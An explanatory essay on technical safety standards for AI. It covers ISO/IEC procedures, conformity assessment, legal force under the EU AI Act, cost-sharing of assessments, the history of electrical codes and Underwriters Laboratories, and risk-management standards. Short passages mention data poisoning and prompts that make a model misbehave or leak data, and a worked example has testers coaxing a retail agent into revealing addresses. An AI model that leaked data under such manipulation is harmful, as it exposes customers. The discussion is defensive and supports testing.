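# Technical safety standards for AI: what they could specify and whether they would enable deployment

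## What a technical standard is and how it gets force

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements for a product, a system or an organisation, usually with a way to check that they are met. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, how laptops join Wi-Fi networks and how factories manage their effect on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone had more than 24,000 standards in 2023, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023).

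Most artificial intelligence (AI) standards from ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define vocabulary or describe how a company should manage its AI work. Advocates of a new type of AI standard want it to set testable conditions for safe use, which they argue would let buyers, insurers and governments adopt AI where they now hesitate. Critics answer that a standard written today would slow adoption, or that nobody yet knows how to check compliance. Both positions depend on what a standard can contain and what makes people follow it.

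A standard is more specific than a statement of principles. Governments and companies have published many lists of AI principles, such as fairness and transparency, but these give an engineer little to act on. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue for governing AI mainly through private standards. In their view, a standard should turn such principles into verifiable measures.

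### How a draft becomes a standard

A single firm's design can become a standard in practice if enough people adopt it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for running AI models on its chips. Most standards, though, come from standards bodies, which draft and publish them under fixed rules. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations, have worked on AI through a joint committee since 2017. The standards arm of IEEE, a professional organisation for engineers, produced the Wi-Fi standard and now has an AI series. CEN and CENELEC write European standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

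The current ISO/IEC rulebook (2026) sets out how a proposal becomes a published standard. The national bodies that actively participate in the relevant committee first vote on the proposal, normally within 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts to the work. The experts then write a working draft. According to ISO, they act as independent experts and do not represent their countries. Next, the committee circulates a draft for at least eight weeks and must respond to every comment. It may go through several drafts before the chair decides there is consensus.

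In a standards committee, consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important group of stakeholders. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition, and if it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they can't, they may record the objection and proceed, and the objector may appeal.

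After that every national body gets a vote, including those that took no part in the drafting. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. A fairly small minority of countries can therefore hold up a draft that most active members support. For example, if 30 active members split 21 to 9 in favour and ten other countries split 8 to 2, the draft has the support of 70 per cent of active members, but it fails because 11 of the 40 votes (27.5 per cent) are negative.

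The default periods for voting and comment total 32 weeks, excluding drafting. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee gets one extension of up to a year. A committee that cannot settle the technical issues in time may publish a Technical Specification, an intermediate document, while work on the full standard continues.

Narayanan and colleagues give two reasons why AI standards have been slow to appear. First, people disagree about what counts as AI, which makes it hard to agree on measurements. Second, the technology changes quickly and varies with its use, so a standard written around one architecture may soon be useless. How serious the second problem is depends on the kind of requirement the drafters choose.

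### What a standard can require

An electric heater and an AI agent that answers a retailer's customers can illustrate the main kinds.

| Kind of requirement | Electric heater | AI customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Process: how an organisation works | The maker keeps a risk register and investigates every reported fire | The retailer reviews a sample of conversations each week and records what it changed |
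| Performance: a measurable result, with the design left open | The casing stays below a set temperature after an hour at full power | The agent makes the wrong refund decision in fewer than a set share of cases |
| Design: how the product is built | A switch cuts the power if the heater tips over | The agent passes any refund above a fixed sum to a human |
| Documentation: what the supplier must write down | A label gives the rated power and the safe distance from curtains | The supplier lists known limitations and test results |
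| Test method: how to measure | A laboratory runs the heater in a room at a set temperature, with sensors at named points | An assessor sends a set of requests, some of them attempts at fraud, and scores the replies by a published rule |

A standard can specify how a product must perform or how it must be designed, and the choice matters most for a young technology. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, compare two standards for a water pipe. One sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and the maker may use any material that passes. The other requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel however well it performs. They recommend performance requirements where possible, so that the standard does not impede innovation. This advice suits AI, where a rule about internal design may still be in force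 after developers have stopped using that design.

However, a performance requirement is only as good as its test. Any competent laboratory can measure the temperature of a heater's casing and get about the same answer, but an agent's measured failure rate depends on which customer requests the tester picks and who decides whether a reply was wrong. Mueller and Yoo expect such tests to differ between applications, since a driving system and a diagnostic tool need different trials.

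Setting the limit also requires a judgement that laboratory tests cannot settle. Standards writers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, which is the wording in WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*. This definition allows some risk. Acceptable risk is the level of expected harm that a standard or regulator allows for a given use. Wrong answers about opening hours need a different limit from wrong answers about whether a recalled heater is safe to plug in, even when the same agent gives both.

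### Who checks

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets a standard. A NIST presentation breaks it into four questions: how the product, system or organisation should perform, how anyone knows that it does, who vouches for it, and what assurance there is that it will continue to. The evidence may come from tests, audits of records, or inspections, which often rely on professional judgement.

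The maker can check conformity itself and sign a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps say companies generally use such declarations when a failure would do little harm, when the law penalises selling non-conforming products, or when someone can remove those products from the market. The buyer can also check. A retailer might test an agent on a month of old customer messages before signing the contract, though the next retailer would have to repeat the work.

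Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. The certifier has no stake in the sale, and one certificate can serve many buyers. But the certifier's independence is limited because it has a financial interest in the assessment, as the NIST presentation mentions. Accreditation partly addresses this by having an accreditation body examine whether certifiers are competent and impartial.

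Buyers need to check what a certificate covers. Many certificates cover a management system, meaning the way an organisation runs its work, and auditors grant them after examining policies, procedures and how staff carry them out. A company could hold a valid certificate of this kind even if no outsider had ever tested its AI agent.

Certificates also go out of date, so certifiers repeat some of the checks, which is called surveillance. For radio transmitters, the US Federal Communications Commission requires certifiers to take samples from suppliers or the market and check them again. A heater stays much the same in the months after it passes, but an AI agent may get a new model or new instructions in that time. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that US government agencies set up procedures for re-testing AI systems as they change.

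### How a voluntary document gains force

Publishing a standard doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, but some standards spread anyway. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes standards that firms want to follow from those that need enforcement. A phone maker gains by using the same protocol as its rivals, because a phone that can call only phones of its own brand is worth little. A firm that follows a pollution limit pays for it while other people get the benefit, so each firm does better by ignoring the limit unless someone outside changes the incentives. Safety requirements are often like pollution limits, at least when the people at risk are not the ones paying for the product.

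Contracts are the most direct way to change those incentives. In the US Department of Defense, Cihon writes, a project manager can cite a standard in the request for proposals, include it in the contract and use it to judge the contractor's work. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. Commercial and reputational pressure can lead many organisations to adopt a standard. By 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, although certifying one site could cost more than $100,000. Cihon adds that the standard has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expects AI standards to be a partial remedy too. He thinks market pressure will be weakest for requirements far from any sale, such as safety practices in basic research.

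Insurers can reinforce the contract by charging less to firms that comply, or by refusing to cover those that do not. Electrical safety is the usual precedent. The evidence for AI is thin. Cihon states in a single sentence that standards can lower premiums and offer protection in lawsuits, and his main source is a master's thesis he co-wrote on European cybersecurity certification.

Lawmakers can go further and make a standard compulsory by citing it in a regulation. A World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges member states to use international standards in their technical regulations where these exist and are effective and appropriate. How far this obligation applies to AI is uncertain. States may depart from international standards for urgent reasons of safety or national security, and Cihon reports that scholars disagree about whether the agreement covers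 purely digital goods.

The European Union links standards to law more loosely. Its AI Act states many duties in general terms, and CEN and CENELEC write the details in harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat them as meeting the corresponding legal duties unless evidence shows otherwise. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to show that it meets those duties in another way.

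In October 2026 the European Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI systems, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Its legal effect will come later because the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The presumption of conformity also covers only what the standard covers, so a company that follows a quality management standard gains no presumption about its product's accuracy.

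This arrangement lets private drafting bodies help determine what a law means in practice. In November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in the drafting (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Courts can give a technical standard weight even where no contract or statute mentions it. In many legal systems, a company that causes harm is liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Lawyers call that test a "standard" too. Mueller and Yoo explain that in legal writing a standard is an open-ended test that a judge applies after the event, while a rule is precise and known in advance, so a technical standard is closer to what lawyers call a rule. A technical standard can help a court decide what reasonable care requires.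 If a customer sues a retailer over its agent's bad advice, either side can cite whether the retailer followed a relevant technical standard.

Neither move settles the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for sailing without working radio receivers, although carrying them was not yet customary in the trade. A safe harbour would offer more certainty, because it legally protects those who meet a stated set of requirements. There are proposals to create one for AI.

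### Models and systems

Whoever drafts an AI standard has to decide whether it covers the model or the system. The model is the trained network, which a retailer will often license from an AI company. The system is the model together with its tools, permissions, monitoring and users. For the customer-service agent, the system includes the order database, permission to issue refunds, a filter on outgoing messages and the staff who take over difficult cases.

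One model may be used in thousands of systems, and test results for the model do not carry over to all of them. Testing the model alone cannot show whether the agent gives refunds too freely, because that depends partly on the agent's permissions. Testing the agent also cannot show what the same model might do for someone who removes the filter. Carnahan and Phelps describe the same problem with coffee pots. A standard that covers only the cord cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, because it does not cover the heating element.

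The AI Act regulates both AI systems, according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Proposals about models mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Many of these proposals set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of a failure or misuse. For a system in a stated use, the developer may instead have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use.

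Companies often deploy models that other companies trained, so they depend on what those developers disclose. Mueller and Yoo suggest a standard format for reporting a model's architecture, training data, test results and known limitations, so that a firm building on the model can judge whether it suits the intended use and add its own safeguards.

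## The argument that standards enable deployment

A supplier's disclosures help a buyer only if the buyer can judge them, and most buyers of AI can't. A retailer shopping for an AI customer-service agent knows its own refund policy but has little idea how often the agent will misstate it. The supplier knows more, but the retailer can't simply rely on its word because it wants the sale. So the retailer either does without the agent or pays for an assessment that the next retailer will have to repeat.

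Advocates of technical standards think a shared standard would end this duplication. If buyers, suppliers and assessors agreed on what to test and what counts as a pass, one assessment could serve every buyer with a similar use. Firms in a supply chain could rely on one another's work without redoing it. Insurers and courts would also have a benchmark for judging a company. Mueller and Yoo describe the benefit as lower uncertainty and lower transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding and checking a partner and agreeing terms.

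Mueller and Yoo also expect someone to write detailed requirements for AI whatever happens. Legislators or regulators may write them in advance, or lawyers may infer them from court decisions after people are harmed. If so, a company that deploys AI before a standard exists still faces requirements but has to guess what they are, which gives it another reason to wait.

If a supplier commissions a single report without a standard and sends it to every customer, customers who have not agreed on the questions will each find something missing from the answers and send their own questionnaire.

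### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI agent is worth $100,000 to a buyer over the life of a contract, and a serious failure in that time would cost the buyer $2 million. Without good evidence, the buyer assumes a 6 per cent chance of failure. The expected loss is then $120,000, which is more than the agent is worth, so the buyer declines. If someone demonstrates that the chance is only 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $20,000. The buyer can then expect to gain $80,000, minus what it has to pay for the demonstration.

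| Situation | Expected loss | Cost of assessment to each buyer | Net result for each buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment; the buyer assumes 6 per cent | $120,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| Each buyer pays for its own assessment, which establishes 1 per cent | $20,000 | $90,000 | −$10,000 |
| 50 buyers share one $500,000 assessment | $20,000 | $10,000 | +$70,000 |
| A standard requires each buyer to obtain a $90,000 certificate | $20,000 | $90,000 | −$10,000 |

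Buyers deploy only when they share the cost of an assessment. A $90,000 certificate prevents deployment just as a $90,000 private assessment does, because the buyer pays the same either way. A standard therefore helps only if it brings the cost per buyer below $80,000, which for a $500,000 assessment requires at least seven buyers.

The buyers' uses must also be similar enough for the 1 per cent figure to hold for all of them. A buyer with an unusual use can still benefit if its extra tests cost less than the $70,000 it gains from sharing. The calculation also assumes that buyers care only about averages. A small firm that a $2 million loss would bankrupt might refuse even at 1 per cent unless an insurer took on part of the risk.

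The 6 per cent might be the average for a market in which half the agents carry a 1 per cent risk and half an 11 per cent risk. A buyer who can't tell them apart turns down both, so the maker of a safer agent loses sales. A shared assessment lets that maker show that its agent is safer. It also gives buyers a reason to refuse the riskier agents, whose expected loss is $220,000. A standard that opens the market to some products therefore has to keep others out, because buyers would learn nothing from a pass that every product received.

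The argument assumes that buyers hold back because they doubt that AI systems are safe. A hospital whose records are too disorganised for an AI system to use will not deploy one just because it is certified.

### Products that several firms build

The worked example has one supplier and several buyers, but many AI products come from a chain of firms. One company gathers data, another trains a model, a third fine-tunes it (trains it further on specialised examples) and a fourth runs the finished product. Yoo (2026) argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that standards make such a chain, or "stack", workable.

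Yoo begins by noting that governments that once concentrated on AI's harms now talk more about growth. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 stresses faster innovation, and the European Commission has proposed relaxing parts of the AI Act. Britain has proposed "sandboxes", in which regulators temporarily relax rules so that firms can try AI products in real conditions. Australia has shelved a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Yoo concludes that the debate about standards should turn to what they make possible, and he expects lower risk to follow as a side effect.

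His case for standards draws on research into modularity, the practice of dividing a complex product into parts that separate teams can make. The firms need to agree which of them handles each function and what data passes between the parts. They also need to know how each part will behave in different situations, so they can interpret its output correctly. Suppose a model developer expects the retailer to block requests for other customers' addresses, while the retailer expects the model to refuse them. Each firm could then test its own part and find nothing wrong, yet the agent would still hand out addresses.

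Physical products have the same problem. Firefighters who came from Washington to help with the Baltimore fire of 1904 found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants, as Rhodes recounts in *Conflagration in Baltimore* (2015). They improvised adapters, but the water pressure dropped.

Yoo says the only alternative to such agreement is for a single company to provide each AI system whole, but firms can also settle the same matters by contract. A standard saves them from negotiating separately with every partner, which helps more as the number of partners grows. Ten model developers and 100 deployers, for example, could need up to 1,000 separate agreements. Yoo argues more persuasively that, unless firms trust one another's word, each must verify that the others' parts perform as expected, which requires a common measure.

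He expects each industry to need its own standard, perhaps with some shared core. This is sensible, but it means fewer buyers can share an assessment, and a narrow field may have too few buyers to cover the cost of an assessment.

### Yoo's five components

Yoo proposes that an AI standard should cover performance requirements, data disclosure, validation methods, protection against attack and acceptable risk. For performance requirements, he points to an IEEE standard on automated driving. Its drafters addressed seven common traffic scenarios rather than trying to define safe driving in general. They listed 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection and six that need real-world validation.

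A firm building on a model needs to know where the training data came from, how much there was, and how accurate and recent it is. It also needs to know the data's range, because models do better on cases that fall between their training examples than on cases beyond them. It needs to know about correlations in the data because these can cause bias. For example, a lender may bar a model from using applicants' race, but the model may still infer it from their addresses. The firm should also know how much of the data was synthetic (artificially generated), because too much of it eventually makes a model worse.

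Old data can also become unreliable for predicting the future. Zillow, an American property company, bought houses that an algorithm identified as undervalued. It closed the programme after losing more than $1 billion when the housing market changed during the COVID pandemic.

Yoo accepts that complete disclosure is impractical for very large training sets and suggests focusing on the data that matter most for the intended use. Companies may resist even that. A California law has required disclosures about training data since January 2026, and the AI company xAI has challenged it in court, arguing in part that it would have to reveal trade secrets. Yoo's advice about ranges and correlations works for a model that predicts house prices from a table of features, but it suits language models less well, because they learn from a vast body of text with no comparable list of columns.

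He argues that no tester can cover every situation, so the next firm in the chain needs to know which validation methods the supplier used. The IEEE drafters list seven: a systematic process, a design with safety built into its architecture, formal (mathematical) methods, robustness, simulation, trials on a closed course and trials on public roads. Yoo wants AI developers to combine several kinds of test and to keep evaluating after deployment, because some behaviour appears only at scale. Knowing the test method also helps a buyer spot a model that scores well on the test without being good at the task.

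Protection against attack covers training, when an attacker may plant harmful examples in the data, and use, when an attacker may write prompts that make the model misbehave or reveal its training data. The supplier has to describe its defences before other firms can rely on them, but a detailed description also helps attackers. Yoo does not resolve this conflict.

The standard has to address acceptable risk because AI systems always make some errors. A retailer whose agent answers a million questions a year with 99.999 per cent accuracy should expect about ten wrong answers. Yoo wants the supplier to state what level of risk it considers acceptable, measured against what would happen without the AI.

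Apart from the performance requirements, these components mostly make the supplier disclose information. Even for acceptable risk, the supplier states a level and the buyer decides whether to accept it. This leaves the buyer with more work than in the worked example. A retailer with a full account of the training data and test methods must still use it to estimate how often its own agent will fail. If the retailer has to hire an expert for that, it is paying for a private assessment again.

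### Harms to outsiders

Yoo expects better-functioning supply chains to lower risk because no firm in them wants to deploy a system that performs poorly. He argues that the company supplying the final product bears the most liability, so it has a strong reason to keep badly designed or biased systems off the market.

This is reasonable when the victim is a customer. A shopper whose refund goes missing knows whom to blame, can complain or sue, and can shop elsewhere. It is weaker for people outside the contract. If a screening tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn of the error. Other victims may not be able to trace the harm to a company, or a lawsuit may cost more than they could recover. And a company with $500,000 in assets can't pay $2 million in damages.

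To include such harms in the worked example, suppose the buyer would bear only $100,000 of the $2 million loss and outsiders would bear the rest. At a 6 per cent risk, the buyer's expected loss is $6,000, so it gains $94,000 by deploying the agent with no assessment. If it pays its $10,000 share of the assessment and gets the 1 per cent agent, it gains $89,000. The buyer therefore prefers the unassessed agent, although this raises the expected loss to outsiders from $19,000 to $114,000. With these figures, a buyer has a financial reason to pay for the assessment only if it would bear more than a tenth of the total loss.

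The final supplier also may not bear most of the liability. According to an article in The Dispatch, it is hard to determine under liability law how much responsibility developers bear when others misuse their models. While that is unsettled, each firm in the supply chain can hope that a court will hold another firm liable.

Liability can create demand for a standard when customers are at risk, but when outsiders are at risk, firms need some other pressure to comply, as they do with pollution limits.

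Fire posed a similar problem in American cities. In 1916 the zoologist Maynard Metcalf, whom Rhodes quotes, complained that owners found it simpler to insure a building than to make it fireproof. Insurance protected the owner, but a fire could still spread to the neighbours.

### How electricity got its safety standards

Fire insurers began writing rules for electricity early. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) traces the American electrical code to a document that the New York Board of Fire Underwriters (insurers) issued in October 1881.

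The best-known episode came at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. The organisers had run miles of wiring through buildings with flammable plaster-and-jute façades, and in 1892 the fair's insurers considered refusing cover. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, the threat led the fair's director to strengthen the fire department and water supply and adopt stricter inspections. The insurers also brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to examine the wiring, exhibits and fire alarms. They then issued the policies, at least partly because of his inspections.

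On 10 July 1893, the fair's cold-storage building burned. *Eyewitness to the Cold Storage Building Fire* (2024) counts twelve firefighters and three other workers killed. Scientific American's *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, which Underwriters Laboratories sponsored, puts the toll at 17 and attributes the fire to a badly designed smokestack. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* states that the fair had no major electrical fire, although it used about 160,000 light bulbs.

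Merrill had once urged his Boston employer, an insurers' association, to test electrical equipment before the public could buy it, but the association refused. After the fair he found backers among insurers and some manufacturers. In March 1894 he ran his first test, in a room above a Chicago fire patrol station, with $350 worth of equipment. The next year he and his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The business became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

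Meanwhile the rules for installing wires had multiplied, and by 1896 five American codes were in use, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. PASS National, a trade association, calls this a nightmare for manufacturers, electricians, insurers and consumers. In March 1896 delegates from electrical companies, insurers, architects and fire engineers met in New York to agree on one code. According to the minutes of this National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, C. H. Wilmerding, who spoke for the power stations, complained that companies like his were often advised to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules. He said they wanted rules that lasted. The National Board of Fire Underwriters published its first *National Electrical Code* in 1897.

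In 1906 UL added a label for products that passed its tests. The maker paid whether the product passed or failed, and about half failed. In 1916 a test took a month on average. UL also sent inspectors to factories to check that later goods matched the sample. Brearley (1923), in *A Symbol of Safety*, whose copyright UL holds, reports that manufacturers used 50 million labels in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1922. A maker could spread the cost of one investigation over every socket or fuse it sold.

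Some manufacturers also learned of problems in their own factories through UL's inspections. Brearley describes one who thought UL's visits to his twelve plants were unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter. UL's inspectors found that staff were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods, problems that took three years to fix.

### What the standards contributed

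UL Research Institutes credits the fair with helping to show that people could use alternating current safely. That is plausible, but no published UL standard was involved. An engineer's inspection and better fire protection secured the insurance, and UL did not publish its first standard, for fire doors, until 1903, as Brady notes in *129 Years* (2023). The insurers' wiring rules are a more plausible cause, because they were in place before most of this growth. But these histories contain no estimate of how many more buildings got electricity because of the rules or the label.

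The most direct evidence of the label's value comes from a Brooklyn auction in 1922. Brearley reports that dealers bid ten dollars a hundred for a case of electrical receptacles that the auctioneer described as approved. When the buyer discovered that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the best bid was four dollars. The dealers plainly valued the listing, and the auction shows demand moving from one product to another. It is little evidence about total demand, because choosing a listed receptacle over an unlisted one is a separate decision from installing electricity.

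Insurers gave the dealers' customers a strong reason to care about standards. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised mill owners to write the national code and a list of approved fittings into every contract for electrical work. Ignoring such advice could be costly because, as Rhodes explains, lenders required fire insurance.

The effect of insurance prices is less clear. Rhodes cites the sociologist Marc Schneiberg, who found that in 1904 insurers typically did not charge less for fire-resistant buildings. Many didn't mind high losses as long as they could raise premiums to match. But the historian Baranoff describes some local insurance boards that, from the 1880s on, penalised defects and rewarded improvements. Discounts for safer buildings evidently existed in some places but became common only later, as political pressure and competition made it harder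 for insurers to keep raising rates.

Local governments made electrical rules compulsory where insurers could not. At the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, Morris Mead of Pittsburgh said that insurers could enforce rules in some places, but that others needed city ordinances. William Brophy described contractors in Boston who did bad work for less than the proper cost and hid it from the inspectors. A voluntary code would not have stopped them. The national code is still a model that has legal force only where a state, county or city adopts it. IEEE's *National Electric Code* reports that the great majority of states have done so.

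Rhodes attributes the end of city-wide fires to electrical standards, building codes, better firefighting, the spread of electricity itself, and safety improvements that owners made to lower their insurance premiums. Electricity presumably helped because it replaced open flames. If so, its adoption was both a cause and a result of greater safety, which makes the effect of the standards even harder to isolate.

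The national code seems to deserve credit for replacing several sets of rules with one, and the label for letting people rely on tests they could not run or interpret. Insurers were among those people. The publisher of Pierce and Richardson's handbook, which reprinted the 1896 code, remarked that insurance companies looked to the code for guidance without knowing the reasons for its rules. Without the code, insurers and cities would probably have gone on enforcing their own rules, and electricity would have spread with more expense and confusion. Avoiding that was a real benefit, but a smaller one than making electrification possible.

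Insurers' influence also had a downside. IAEI Magazine, a journal for electrical inspectors, published a complaint that inspectors whose job was to prevent fires had drifted towards prohibition, and that electrical firms felt they had to overcome the insurers to make any progress with the code. Inspectors have a reason to be too strict, because they are blamed for fires but not for useful installations that never get built.

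### Where electricity and AI differ

Fire insurers had a strong interest in good tests because they paid for fire damage. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they founded and funded laboratories to protect both cities and their own profits. They could also learn from a long record of claims. With AI, some losses will fall on people whom no policy covers, and the worst failures may be too rare to leave much of a record.

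AI safeguards also differ from electrical safety devices in that people will deliberately try to defeat them. UL had some experience of this problem. By 1923 it had a department for burglary protection, and Brearley describes engineers trying to outwit burglars over safes and alarms. But an attacker can try thousands of prompts on an AI system from another country, whereas a burglar had to turn up in person with tools.

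A laboratory also tests only for the dangers its staff have in mind. Merrill's first official test was of an asbestos paper whose maker called it fireproof and non-absorbent. He confirmed that it would not burn but found that it was absorbent and not a good insulator. He had no reason to test what happened to people who breathed the fibres. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that the work of fire-safety experts, including its own, helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. An AI standard could likewise help to spread a product that is safe against every harm the standard lists but dangerous in a way it omits.

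Because copies of a program are identical, nobody needs to visit factories to look for bad batches, but any flaw the test misses is in every copy. An insurer could then face claims from many customers at once, as New York's fire insurers did in 1835, when a single fire bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 local companies, by Baranoff's count. The industry responded by spreading its policies across many cities, but that would not help an insurer whose customers in every city used the same faulty model.

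## Requirements on how a developer manages risk

A list of tests can miss a danger, as Merrill's tests did with asbestos, so some standards writers place their requirements on the organisation that builds or runs the AI. These require it to look for risks, decide how much risk to accept, act on what it finds, keep records, and repeat the work when something changes.

One reason is that AI models change faster than standards do. ISO reviews its standards every five years, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a comparison from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A fixed limit on how often a model may fail a named test would have to stay useful through several generations of models, whereas a duty to reassess a system whenever its model changes applies to any model.

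Process rules can also cover risks that their drafters did not foresee. Instead of listing hazards, general risk standards contain procedures for finding them, such as examining who could be affected and how. Such a procedure might not have led Merrill to consider harm to the lungs, but a duty to follow up complaints after the sale would have given him a better chance of discovering it.

The same risk process can serve many products. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that a general AI standard cannot set one error limit for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A general standard can still require a risk process in both sectors. The OCC (2026), a US federal bank regulator, takes this approach in its framework for examiners, which covers AI in credit decisions,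 payments, fraud detection and customer service, with common components for testing, documentation and independent challenge.

Finally, auditors can already check a developer's risk management process. Testing an AI agent is harder, because the same model can answer the same question differently and a small change in the test data can sharply lower its score. To find out whether managers reviewed a risk in March and what they decided, an auditor needs only the minutes and someone to interview. Outsiders can also grade published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management standards. These grades measure what a company has promised, which may differ from what it does.

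### What the existing standards require

A company can have its management of AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) lists the standard's seven main clauses: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The company decides which of its AI activities the management system covers and identifies its role in them, such as developer or customer. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.

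The planning clause contains the central requirements. According to Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a training company's guide, the organisation must assess how serious and likely each risk is and decide which risks need action. It must then choose controls, compare them with a list in the standard's annex, add any that are missing and get management's approval. It must separately assess how the system could affect people and society, including through misuse. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a catalogue entry for the 2026 European edition, lists the later steps as monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and correcting failures.

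ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on AI risk, based on ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. It gives more detail on how to judge a risk. Before assessing any risk, the company should decide how to measure consequences and likelihood, how to combine them into a level of risk, and how to account for several risks that occur together or in sequence. It should also collect public information about comparable systems on the market.

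NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities. "Map" covers why the organisation is building the system, where people will use it and whom it may affect. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to act on and how. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that a companion document for generative AI suggests more than 200 actions across twelve categories of risk. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor with the same four functions, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's new term for AI.

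These documents define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. A retailer could therefore rank a leak of customers' addresses by the likely fine. ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects for this by requiring an assessment of effects on people. The EU's AI Act starts from harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the risk management standard that CEN and CENELEC are drafting has to support that approach. Their quality management standard, EN 18286, supports a separate article, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting, monitoring after sale and record-keeping.

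Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have similar duties under the EU's Code of Practice, which is not a standard. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, explains that these developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

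### One risk from start to finish

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 200,000 conversations a month and can look up any order. Staff looking for risks notice that a customer might talk the agent into revealing someone else's address. The agent might also confuse two orders and send an address by mistake. The retailer enters both possibilities in its risk register and makes the head of customer service responsible for them.

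To assess deliberate attempts, the retailer first decides to accept at most one leak a year. Testers then try 2,000 times to extract an address and succeed six times, a rate of 0.3 per cent. Past records suggest that one conversation in 1,000 contains such an attempt, or 2,400 a year. The retailer should therefore expect about seven leaks a year, which is above its limit.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards writers on safety, ranks risk treatments by preference: a safer design, then protective devices, then information for users. The retailer changes the database so that the agent can open only the logged-in customer's orders. Some people order without an account, so for them the retailer adds a filter that blocks addresses in outgoing messages. Guide 51 calls for evaluating the risk again after treatment, so the testers make another 2,000 attempts, and none succeeds.

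Even if the true failure rate were about 0.15 per cent, one such test in 20 would produce no failures. At that rate the retailer would have three or four leaks a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets its own limit, the retailer would need about 7,200 attempts without a failure, and the result would hold only if real customers tried the same tricks as the testers. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework specifies the number of attempts.

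If an address does leak, the retailer also has to be able to find out what happened. For AI systems that use software tools, Bisconti and Galisai recommend logging each tool the system used, the instructions it sent and what came back. They would also record the model's version and synchronised timestamps, and protect the log against tampering. An investigator could then see which order the agent opened and whether the filter ran. But the log would contain customers' addresses, so the retailer has to restrict access to it and enter that risk in the register too.

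Reviews take place at set intervals and after certain events. If the supplier releases a new model, the retailer repeats the tests under a rule it wrote in advance. If an address leaks, the retailer can draw on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. They include keeping evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity and checking containment before restarting the agent.

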